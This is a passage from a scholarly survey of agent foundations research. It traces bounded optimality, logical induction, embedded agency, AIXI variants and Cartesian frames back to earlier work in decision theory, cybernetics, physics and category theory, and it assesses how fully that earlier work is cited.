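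Russell and Subramanian identified the best program in simpler cases. Their agents run a fixed sequence of rules, each of which takes a known time t and recommends an action of known expected quality q. When time runs out, the agent acts on the best recommendation. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If an action loses value c for every second of delay, the best program is the single rule with the highest q − ct.

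If the deadline is random, running several rules in sequence can beat running the highest-quality rule alone. Suppose three rules have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds. The 7-second rule alone finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no program does better. Russell and Subramanian gave algorithms for finding the best sequence and tested them on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At the sorter's best speed, the optimal sequence of neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware.

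Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser property on the model of the theory of algorithms, which ignores constant factors in running time. A program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a constant k such that, for every rival program l′ and all sufficiently complex environments,

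V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here n is the complexity of the environment, V* is the program's worst result at that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. Such a program needs at most a fixed-factor speedup to match any other program.

They then showed how to build one program that has this property whatever the deadline turns out to be. It runs a series of programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. Suppose each of these is the best program for its deadline, and another program, designed for the true deadline, answers after t seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and the programs up to and including that one take less than 4t seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, the series therefore produces an answer at least as good as the other program's within t seconds.

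Russell and Subramanian conceded that they had covered only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve in more complex programs. They hoped designers could combine asymptotically optimal components into larger systems.

### Costly thinking in games and in people

Game theorists also studied the choice of programs. When two players with unlimited computing power play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, they defect in every round in any equilibrium. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that the players can cooperate almost all the time if each is a machine with too few internal states to exploit knowing which round is last.

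*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), first drafted in 2007, gives a general theory of such games. Each player chooses a program and receives a penalty for the computation it uses. Some familiar results then fail, including the guarantee that a game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the penalty is slightly larger for randomizing than for playing the same move every time. Against an opponent who randomizes evenly, all moves do equally well, so a player does better by always playing rock and avoiding the larger penalty. But then the opponent should always play paper, the first player should switch to scissors, and so on without end. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, penalties can help the players. If the penalty for counting the rounds exceeds the gain from defecting in the last one,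 both may do best to cooperate first and then copy each other's previous move. The paper also gives conditions under which equilibria exist.

Psychologists use bounded optimality to explain human behaviour. In *resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, a researcher works out the best way to perform a task with limited time and mental capacity, then compares the result with what people do. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting from an arbitrary starting number usually stop too close to it. Lieder and Griffiths argue that it can be rational to stop early and accept some bias, because each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before. They credited bounded optimality to Horvitz and to Russell and Subramanian, which shows that researchers in another field could find this work.

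### What MIRI asked for

In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein described a box containing a contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the contraption is built and still not know which chute the ball will take, because the consequences are too hard to work out. They listed this problem as logical uncertainty and expected almost all reasoning by a smarter-than-human agent to involve it. Standard probability theory rules out such uncertainty by assuming *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein asked which impossible situations a limited reasoner should treat as possible, and what prior it should have over them.

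Bounded optimality doesn't answer these questions. Russell and Subramanian deliberately judged an agent by what it does, regardless of what it thinks or whether it thinks at all. The best program for a machine may well contain sensible estimates about unproved mathematics, but the definition doesn't specify what those estimates should be.

Soares and Fallenstein nevertheless cited little of the literature on bounded rationality. Their reference list has nothing by Simon, Horvitz, Wefald, Subramanian or Pass. The only work by Good is a 1965 essay on ultraintelligent machines, and the two by Russell are about other subjects. They did better on logical uncertainty, tracing the study of probabilities for logical sentences back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. Their companion paper, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015), also covers historical results on the subject.

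The omission mattered because the agenda called for a measure of how well an agent would achieve its goals in the real world, and Russell and Subramanian had already come close to one. Soares and Fallenstein found the best-known candidate, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, inadequate partly because it scores what the agent observes and not what happens in the world. Russell and Subramanian's V, published in 1995, is closer to what the agenda called for because it scores the history of the world and also accounts for the agent's limited hardware. It would not have satisfied MIRI completely, since it still treats the program as separate from the environment.

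Researchers in MIRI's circle later objected to leaving the optimization to a designer. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) criticized a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which a designer outside the world selects the agent to put into it. Demski and Garrabrant argued that an agent inside the world cannot step outside it to decide how to think. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) similarly objected that Russell's bounded optimality moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who may then face the same paradoxes of self-reference. The objection is sound if bounded optimality is supposed to tell an agent how to reason, but weaker if the aim is to help people decide which AI to build, because those people are outside the program they are choosing.

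### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Good saw this problem in 1950 and proposed weaker laws for limited reasoners. In 1964 Gaifman defined consistency for probabilities over all the sentences of a formal language, which gave such reasoners an ideal to approximate. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the rule about implication until someone has proved the implication. He also called for a weaker version of the *Dutch book* test, which requires that a rational person's probabilities never let a bookmaker set up bets that are certain to lose them money. None of this work settled what probability to give a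 statement before there is a proof.

According to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, its researchers could at first make a reasoner respect logical relations between unproved claims, or make it learn statistical patterns such as the frequency of 7s in π, but not both at once. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) achieved both by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits at its prices. If the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, a trader could sell a share in each new digit and make an average of 40 cents on each, so the price has to approach 10 cents. The paper proves that a computer can produce such prices.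 Its algorithm combines more and more traders into one and each day looks for prices at which the combined trader would not want to trade.

Garrabrant and colleagues credited earlier work carefully. They listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty and traced most of them to earlier writers. They designed their algorithm to have two of these properties, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. They described their approach as similar in spirit to Hacking's and credited three computer scientists with a similar use of markets for learning. By the standard for these cases, they answered an old question by a new method. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the result the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. The algorithm is impractical, as Garrabrant and colleagues admitted,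 because it is very inefficient and may take extremely long to reach good estimates. It also doesn't choose what to think about, which was the purpose of metareasoning. Critch and Krueger added that the theory doesn't predict how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

### Learning which advice to follow

The obvious next step, letting an agent maximize expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities, fails for a reason familiar from FDT. The agent would need to estimate what would happen if it took actions that it won't take, and it never sees whether those estimates are right. Oesterheld and colleagues instead judge an agent only by rewards it has actually received.

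Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
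- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total of (reward − promise) over those tests falls without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a fixed payment or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may take longer than the age of the universe. Suppose instead that the agent tests a hypothesis that always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, about 0.01 more per test than promised, so the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. A hypothesis that recommends the fixed payment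 and promises exactly that amount also always delivers what it promises. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to at least 0.5 or the fixed payment, whichever is larger. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it has to earn that much, which it can do only by betting when the payment is below 0.5 and taking the payment when it is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action, and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth, but a small allowance lets them bid again from time to time. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses on its list, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that in general the same amount is not enough.

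The auction has a precedent that Oesterheld and colleagues did not cite. In John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s and Eric Baum's Hayek machine of the 1990s, competing rules also bid for control of a program, using the rewards they have earned. But Holland and Baum wanted systems that learned well in practice, and they did not prove that such an agent meets a general standard of rationality. Oesterheld and colleagues did discuss the closest mathematical theory, which concerns gamblers who choose between slot machines on the advice of experts. That theory compares a gambler's winnings with what other choices would have paid, while Oesterheld and colleagues' theory avoids such comparisons.

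Assuming logical omniscience causes a problem when the environment contains a prediction of the agent. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice and therefore prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The bounded agent finds that it gets nothing whenever it chooses B, and learns to choose A almost every time. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. The theory doesn't guarantee cooperation, since they can also end up defecting almost all the time.

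The theory improves on bounded optimality in that the agent does its own learning and there is a general recipe for building one. But it offers no guarantee about any particular decision. A bounded-optimal mail sorter does as well as its hardware allows from the first letter, whereas an agent of the newer kind may make bad choices for any finite length of time. The newer agent also ignores how its present choice affects later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues accept the lack of a guarantee as unavoidable, arguing that no theory could specify how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

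## Embedded agency and earlier models of agents inside their environment

Agents have limited memory and computing power because they are physical things, smaller than the worlds they act in. In *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared in 2018 as a series of illustrated posts, Demski and Garrabrant argued that this causes problems beyond slow computation. They criticized standard models for putting the agent outside its world, connected to it only by channels for actions and observations. Researchers in computing, robotics, cybernetics and physics had been studying agents and observers inside their worlds since the 1940s.

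### AIXI and the four problems

Demski and Garrabrant's main example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. At each step AIXI sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be producing what it receives, and gives a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long the weight

w(q) = 2^(−ℓ(q))

AIXI halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. It discards every program whose output doesn't match what it has seen. If only the 10-bit and 13-bit programs remained, they would have probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. AIXI then picks the action with the highest average total reward, weighting each remaining program by its probability.

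Every environment that AIXI considers is a program, but no program can compute what AIXI does, so its list of possible worlds leaves out any world that contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a video game player who sees only the screen, presses only the buttons, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Their contrasting example, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change.

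The complaint is not that AIXI is impractical. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory can explain something without anyone being able to run it. They also grant that AIXI predicts well even if the true environment is not on its list, since its total error exceeds that of any predictor on the list by only a fixed amount. But the known guarantees about its actions do assume that the true environment is there, and AIXI can list so many worlds only because it is larger than all of them. Emmy cannot be larger than her world, which leaves her with four problems:

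- decision theory: she must compare several actions, although she will take only one, and which one she takes is itself a fact about her world;
- embedded world-models: she must model a world that is too big to fit in her head and that includes her;
- robust delegation: she must trust successors and later selves that are more capable than she is;
- subsystem alignment: she must keep her parts from working against her, as a part devoted to making money might do even if she wanted the money only to save the world.

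The *five-and-ten problem* illustrates the difficulty of deciding. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. This procedure can fail. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

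1. Suppose P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

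An agent that uses probabilities has trouble too. If it is certain to take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, so calculating its expected utility given that it takes the $5 means dividing zero by zero. One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns what each act leads to. This works for the two bills but fails in a case Demski and Garrabrant describe, where an agent is applying for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft, so the agent could learn from its experiments that stealing is worthwhile, although the interviewer would reject an agent whose policy was to steal.

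### Machines that copy themselves and robots that react

In the late 1940s John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. He avoided this by having the machine use the description twice. One part follows it as instructions for building the new machine, and another part copies it without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine. In his most detailed version, published in 1966 after his death, the machine is a pattern in a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states. The machine is made of the same material as its surroundings, one of the features that Demski and Garrabrant say distinguish Emmy from Alexei.

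Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent cannot fit inside its own head, but von Neumann's machine shows that an agent can still carry a full description of its own design. Programmers call the equivalent trick in software *quining*, and Demski and Garrabrant use it to let the agent and the world in the five-and-ten problem refer to each other's code. Von Neumann's machine can also build something more complicated than itself if someone adds parts to the description. This is relevant to the problem of successors, but the machine has no goals, so the question of whether it can trust what it builds does not arise.

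In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed *situated automata*, a theory of how a simple machine can know about its surroundings. In this theory, a machine in state s knows a fact if that fact is true in every possible situation where the machine is in s. Suppose a robot has one bit of memory, which a bumper switch sets to 1 and a timer resets to 0 after two seconds. Whenever the bit is 1, the robot knows that it has hit something in the last two seconds, although nothing inside it represents obstacles or time. A designer can work out such facts in advance and build a circuit that responds to them.

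This partly solves the problem of modelling a large world, because a small machine can carry information about its world without containing a model of it. But the definition makes the machine logically omniscient. Mathematical truths hold in every situation, so the one-bit robot counts as knowing every digit of π. The designer also has to specify from outside which situations are possible.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots with no central model of the world. In his *subsumption architecture*, the lowest layer of control avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. Higher layers can override signals in lower ones. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, so a robot should look again instead of consulting a stored map. His robots coped with surroundings far too complicated for them to represent. His wiring determined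 which layer took priority when layers conflicted, which is an answer to subsystem alignment, but only for parts that a designer has put there. Demski and Garrabrant were more worried about unintended parts, which can arise when a system searches through a huge number of programs and selects one that has its own aims.

### Limits on regulators and observers

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose that on cold days a heating system sometimes chooses a setting that brings the room to 19 degrees and sometimes one that brings it to 21. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the setting that produces whichever of these temperatures is already more common overall. A good regulator's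 responses to a given state of the system therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest good regulator gives only one response to each state.

"Model" in the title means only that the regulator's response is a function of the system's state. By this definition, a heater that is always off counts as a model of a room that needs no heating. John Wentworth objected to this weakness on LessWrong in 2021 and proved a stronger version. The theorem concerns world-models, but its regulator is outside the system it regulates, much as AIXI is outside its environment.

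Thomas Breuer, a philosopher of physics, proved in 1995 that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. For example, if a world consists of three switches and the observer is the first two, the world has eight possible states but the observer has only four, so "up, up, up" and "up, up, down" look the same to it. Better instruments do not help if they are part of the observer, because its records are part of its own state, and two states of the world that differ only outside the observer contain the same records. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics. It makes one part of the world-model problem precise, and is compatible with von Neumann's machine, since describing a machine's design takes much less information than describing the present state of the world around it.

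*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) covered observation, prediction and memory with one definition. An *inference device* has a setting and gives a yes-or-no answer. The device is part of the universe it makes inferences about, which David Wolpert, then at NASA, called the "embedding property" and described as the crucial property behind the results. Its setting and answer therefore both depend on the complete history of the universe, u. The answer, Y(u), is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a quantity if, for every question of the form "does this quantity equal K?", some setting guarantees the right answer.

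No device can infer everything. Let the quantity be the device's own answer, and ask whether it equals −1. The right answer is yes if the device answers no, and no if it answers yes. A setting that guaranteed the right answer would therefore have to ensure that

Y(u) = −Y(u)

which is impossible, since Y(u) is either 1 or −1. Speed, memory and the laws of physics make no difference. Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) presents the argument as a reply to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held that a vast enough intellect could predict the entire future. The intellect might build a second one to predict whatever defeats the first, but the theorem then applies to the two together.

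Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. Wolpert was mainly interested in the limits themselves, while Demski and Garrabrant wanted to know how an agent should reason despite them. They discuss a partial solution that MIRI researchers published in 2015, the *reflective oracle*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers whether a machine's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given number, even if the machine uses the same oracle. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly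 ½, and the definition allows either answer in that case.

### Orseau and Ring, and what "Embedded Agency" missed

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring came closest to the whole problem in "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (2012). They started from the theory behind AIXI and removed the separation between agent and world in stages. In their final version, the agent is a string of bits in the universe's memory, which the universe runs and can change. The best agent is the string with the highest expected utility among those up to a given length. This is very similar to bounded optimality, except that the universe can rewrite the program.

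In principle the definition covers all four problems, because the best string would handle each of them as well as any string of its length can. But it does not specify how the string would do this, and it relies on the outside designer that Demski and Garrabrant objected to. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) wrote that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but assumes so little that they doubted it was a useful theory of intelligence.

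So Demski and Garrabrant had no single earlier theory to repeat. Von Neumann had explained self-description, the roboticists had shown how to act without a large model, and Breuer and Wolpert had proved limits on what an observer inside a system can know. Only Orseau and Ring had tried to put an entire decision-making agent inside its world, and Demski and Garrabrant cited and discussed their paper. *Embedded Agency* is mostly a list of problems. Demski and Garrabrant call it an informal survey and say it largely rearranges Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. By the standard used for these cases, it combines old questions in a new way.

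The charge of missing citations is better founded. The paper version lists 63 works, of which seven date from before 2000, and none of those is about robots, control systems or physics. It does not cite von Neumann, Rosenschein, Kaelbling, Brooks, Conant and Ashby, Breuer or Wolpert. Breuer and Wolpert proved two claims that Demski and Garrabrant support only informally. The roboticists offer a serious rival view, that an agent in a large world may need almost no model of it. But none of these writers explains how an agent that knows its own program should choose between $5 and $10, so reading them would have improved the survey without solving its first problem.

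### Putting AIXI inside its world

In 2025 two academic papers examined how far AIXI, the model that prompted the complaint, can itself be embedded. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct change, which they call *joint AIXI*. The original AIXI takes its own actions as given and looks for programs that explain its observations, while joint AIXI looks for programs that explain its actions and observations together, as if both came from one source.

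Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter considered a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct rewards so far falls towards zero, whereas for the original AIXI's model it never falls below a fixed positive number. This happens because some of the programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the model's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by their sum corrects this, so that 0.6 and 0.2, for example, become 0.75 and 0.25. With this correction, joint AIXI's model learns any deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever the actions. It is not yet known whether it also learns environments with an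 element of chance.

The negative result is weaker than it sounds, because an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever choose such a harmful sequence. They consider MIRI's reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. It uses a reflective oracle, which allows the agent's list of possible worlds to include worlds that contain agents like itself. A program can approximate this agent's behaviour ever more closely, but the theory still assumes unlimited computing power.

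Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, built a larger theory on the same idea. Most of them work at Google, and Hutter is a co-author. Their agent has beliefs about *universes*, each of which contains both the agent and its environment. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and treats each action it considers as evidence about which universe it is in.

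Suppose such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Gauthier's maximizers faced: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 against 0 if only one defects. The agent gives probability s to universes where the other player runs the same program and will do the same as it does. In the rest, the other player cooperates half the time whatever the agent does. The expected payoffs are then:

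cooperate: 2 × (s + ½(1 − s)) = 1 + s

defect: 3 × ½(1 − s) + 1 × (s + ½(1 − s)) = 2 − s

The agent cooperates if s is above ½. This is the reasoning of EDT, but the theory also explains why the agent should expect such similarities. Like AIXI, the agent gives more weight to universes with shorter programs. If one player's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a prior of this kind always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its environment, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs of agent and environment.

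They also proved that when several of these agents interact, each one's behaviour eventually comes close to the best response according to its own beliefs, provided that each agent gave the true universe some probability from the start. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition in two ways. One uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new construction they call a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that can make consistent predictions about agents who use it. Both require all the agents to share one oracle.

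The theory partly addresses Emmy's first two problems. It gives her a model of a world that includes her, and because she is uncertain which policy she is following, she never has to suppose something logically impossible, whereas followers of FDT do. It also requires her to give every possible action a nonzero probability, which avoids dividing zero by zero. But Demski and Garrabrant had already warned that a little uncertainty does not guarantee sensible estimates. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and it expects a damaged agent to do badly, so it keeps going left. Meulemans and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any fixed policy in any environment, there are beliefs under which their kind of agent will stick to that policy, because it takes any departure from the policy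 as a sign that it lives in a terrible universe.

Meulemans and colleagues say that safe self-modification remains an open problem. Their formal goals for the theory exclude cases where the agent or its environment changes the agent's policy, which Orseau and Ring had allowed. Their agent still exchanges actions and observations with its environment in strict alternation, so it keeps the well-defined input and output channels that Demski and Garrabrant said Emmy lacks.

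This work gives agent foundations substantial credit. Meulemans and colleagues cite *Embedded Agency* as the source of the shift in viewpoint they call for, and they call MIRI's reflective oracles a landmark construction. They also credit an Alignment Forum post by Wyeth with an argument about a related agent, and they supply a rigorous proof for that argument. The May 2025 version of Wyeth and Hutter's paper cites MIRI's work on reflective oracles and Dai's first post on UDT, but not *Embedded Agency*.

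This shows that academics use the field's results, but not yet how widely. Hutter is an author of both papers, and Wyeth, whom Meulemans and colleagues thank for feedback, writes for both the Alignment Forum and academic readers. The two papers cite the older literature no more fully than Demski and Garrabrant do. Both cite Orseau and Ring, and Meulemans and colleagues mention Conant and Ashby in passing, but neither cites von Neumann's work on automata, Brooks, Breuer or Wolpert.

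## Cartesian frames and Chu spaces

Demski and Garrabrant complained that AIXI has a fixed boundary between the agent and its world. Two years later Garrabrant proposed the *Cartesian frame*, a mathematical object that lets a theorist draw the boundary in different places in the same world. Mathematicians had already been studying this object, now called a Chu space, for about forty years. Garrabrant pointed this out himself, so the charge of reinvention depends on how much he added and whether he missed other precedents.

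### What an agent can control and observe

A Cartesian frame starts from a set W of possible worlds. As Garrabrant (2020) defined it in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, it has three parts:

- a set A of ways the agent can be;
- a set E of ways the environment can be;
- a function that assigns a possible world, written a · e, to each pair of an a and an e.

Suppose an agent either carries an umbrella or does not, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. The frame is then a two-by-two matrix, with the agent's options as rows and the weather as columns.

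| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

The entry "ur" is the world in which the agent has an umbrella and it rains. The definition does not mention inputs, outputs or time, because Garrabrant wanted to derive these from the pattern of worlds in the matrix. Other frames can describe the same worlds. In a football match, one frame might treat a whole team as the agent, while another might treat a single player as the agent and the rest of the team as part of the environment.

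Let S be a set of worlds, such as those in which the agent has an umbrella. The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S, and can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside it. If it can do both, it *controls* S. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains, since every row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

The agent can *observe* S if it can make its choice depend on S. Formally, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it must have an option that leads to the same world as a₀ whenever the resulting world is in S, and to the same world as a₁ whenever it is not. The agent above can't observe rain because it has no option of carrying the umbrella only when it rains. An informed agent, which checks the weather before it leaves, has two more rows.

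| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | ur | us |
| Never carry | nr | ns |
| Carry only in rain | ur | ns |
| Carry only in sun | nr | us |

This agent can observe rain. It also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, which the uninformed agent does not.

Garrabrant's first theorem is that no agent can both control and observe the same S, provided that the environment has at least one way to be. The proof is short:

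1. Suppose the agent controls S. Then it has an option a₀ that always leads into S and an option a₁ that never does.
2. If it could also observe S, it would have an option b meaning "if S, do a₁; otherwise, do a₀".
3. Take any e. If b · e is in S, it equals a₁ · e, which is outside S. If b · e is outside S, it equals a₀ · e, which is inside S. Both are impossible, so b does not exist.

In the umbrella example, b would mean "leave the umbrella at home if I am carrying it, and carry it if I am not". Garrabrant thought this result hinted at a notion of time, because the facts an agent can observe must come before the facts it controls.

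These definitions give the words "control" and "observe" unusual meanings. An agent "observes" whatever its choices can depend on, even if the agent perceives nothing. An agent with only one option therefore observes everything, because every conditional plan is the same as that option, while an agent that can bring about any world observes nothing. If a third column stands for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, the informed agent can observe the meteor but no longer controls anything, because every row now contains the meteor world. Garrabrant conceded that some of this is counter-intuitive.

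### The same object in mathematics

Po-Hsiang Chu described the construction in the late 1970s, in a master's thesis under the mathematician Michael Barr. Barr was interested in systems of mathematical objects in which every object has a mirror image, or *dual*. According to de Paiva and Pratt's *Preface* (2006), he knew of only about half a dozen such systems, and Chu's construction gave him many more. A *Chu space* over a set K consists of two sets, A and X, and a function that assigns a member of K to each pair of one element from A and one from X. If X is the set of ways the environment can be and K is the set of possible worlds, this is exactly a Cartesian frame.

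The maps between these objects are also the same. A map from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions. One function, g, runs forward from A to B, and the other, h, runs backward from F to E. For every a in A and f in F, they must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

For example, a map from the uninformed agent's frame to the informed agent's sends "umbrella" to "always carry" and "no umbrella" to "never carry", and leaves the weather unchanged. There is no map in the other direction, because the uninformed agent has no option that matches "carry only in rain". Garrabrant takes a map from one frame to another to mean that the second agent is at least as strong as the first.

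Mathematicians had also defined the main operations on these objects. The dual of a frame swaps its rows and columns, so the environment becomes the agent. The product and the sum each combine two frames. Suppose one frame has only the rain column and another has only the sun column. In their product, the agent picks an option for each frame and the environment determines which frame applies, which gives the informed agent's matrix. In their sum, the agent picks the frame as well as the option. The result has four rows and one column, so the agent controls the weather and can bring about any of the four worlds.

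In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), Garrabrant claimed that the agent of a sum controls only what at least one of the two original agents controls. Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample. The weather frames are another, since the agent of their sum controls whether it rains and neither original agent does.

The *tensor product* describes two agents working as a team. Suppose two guards each have a button, and an alarm sounds if anyone presses one. Each guard's frame has two rows and two columns, because each guard treats the other as part of the environment. The tensor product has four rows, one for each pair of choices. Its two columns are the environments that fit both guards' frames. In one, the alarm sounds if either guard presses. In the other, it sounds whatever they do, as if a third person had pressed a button, which neither guard's frame rules out.

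Garrabrant acknowledged all this in his introduction, writing that Cartesian frames "are exactly Chu spaces" and that he renamed them because of his interpretation and the different mathematical questions it raises. Four days later, he told readers that the next two instalments would be mostly standard facts about Chu spaces, and directed them to Pratt's guide. He also took much of his notation from *linear logic*, which tracks how often a proof uses each premise and was already closely linked to Chu spaces.

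Garrabrant was less complete about earlier interpretations of Chu spaces. In *Games semantics for linear logic* (1991), Lafont and Streicher called them games, made up of strategies, "co-strategies" and a rule for evaluating one against the other. In *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* (1995), Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, treated A as the body and X as the mind, and offered the matrix as an answer to Descartes' problem of how the two could interact. De Paiva and Pratt describe Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman's 1997 book on information as "yet another independent rediscovery of Chu spaces", so other researchers had reinvented the object before Garrabrant adopted it.

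| Interpretation | A | X | Entry in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lafont and Streicher | Strategies | Co-strategies | Result of playing one against the other |
| Pratt | Events of the body | States of the mind | What the event impresses on the state |
| Barwise and Seligman | Particular things | Types | Whether the thing is of that type |
| Garrabrant | Ways the agent can be | Ways the environment can be | The resulting world |

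Both Pratt and Garrabrant had Descartes in mind. Garrabrant chose the name "Cartesian" partly because AIXI is as separate from its world as a Cartesian soul is from its body. Pratt also described a game between Alice and Bob in which Alice has to guard against all of Bob's options at once, much as Garrabrant's agent must allow for every column. Garrabrant's contribution was to use this existing idea of a chooser facing an opponent to define what an agent can control and observe, and what its parts are.

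### Subagents and levels of description

The product can be used to test whether an agent can observe an event, such as rain. One splits the agent's frame into a rainy part and a sunny part, then takes their product. If the product is equivalent to the original frame, the agent can observe rain. The informed agent passes this test, but the uninformed agent fails because the product has two rows that its own frame lacks. Garrabrant gave eight equivalent definitions of observability, several of which use the older operations in this way.

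The notion of a *subagent* has fewer precedents in the work on Chu spaces. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, presented it to philosophers as a novel contribution. Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild are philosophers themselves. The paper describes two basic ways to get a subagent:

- *Committing* removes some of the agent's rows. If the informed agent commits to ignoring the weather, the uninformed agent's frame is left.
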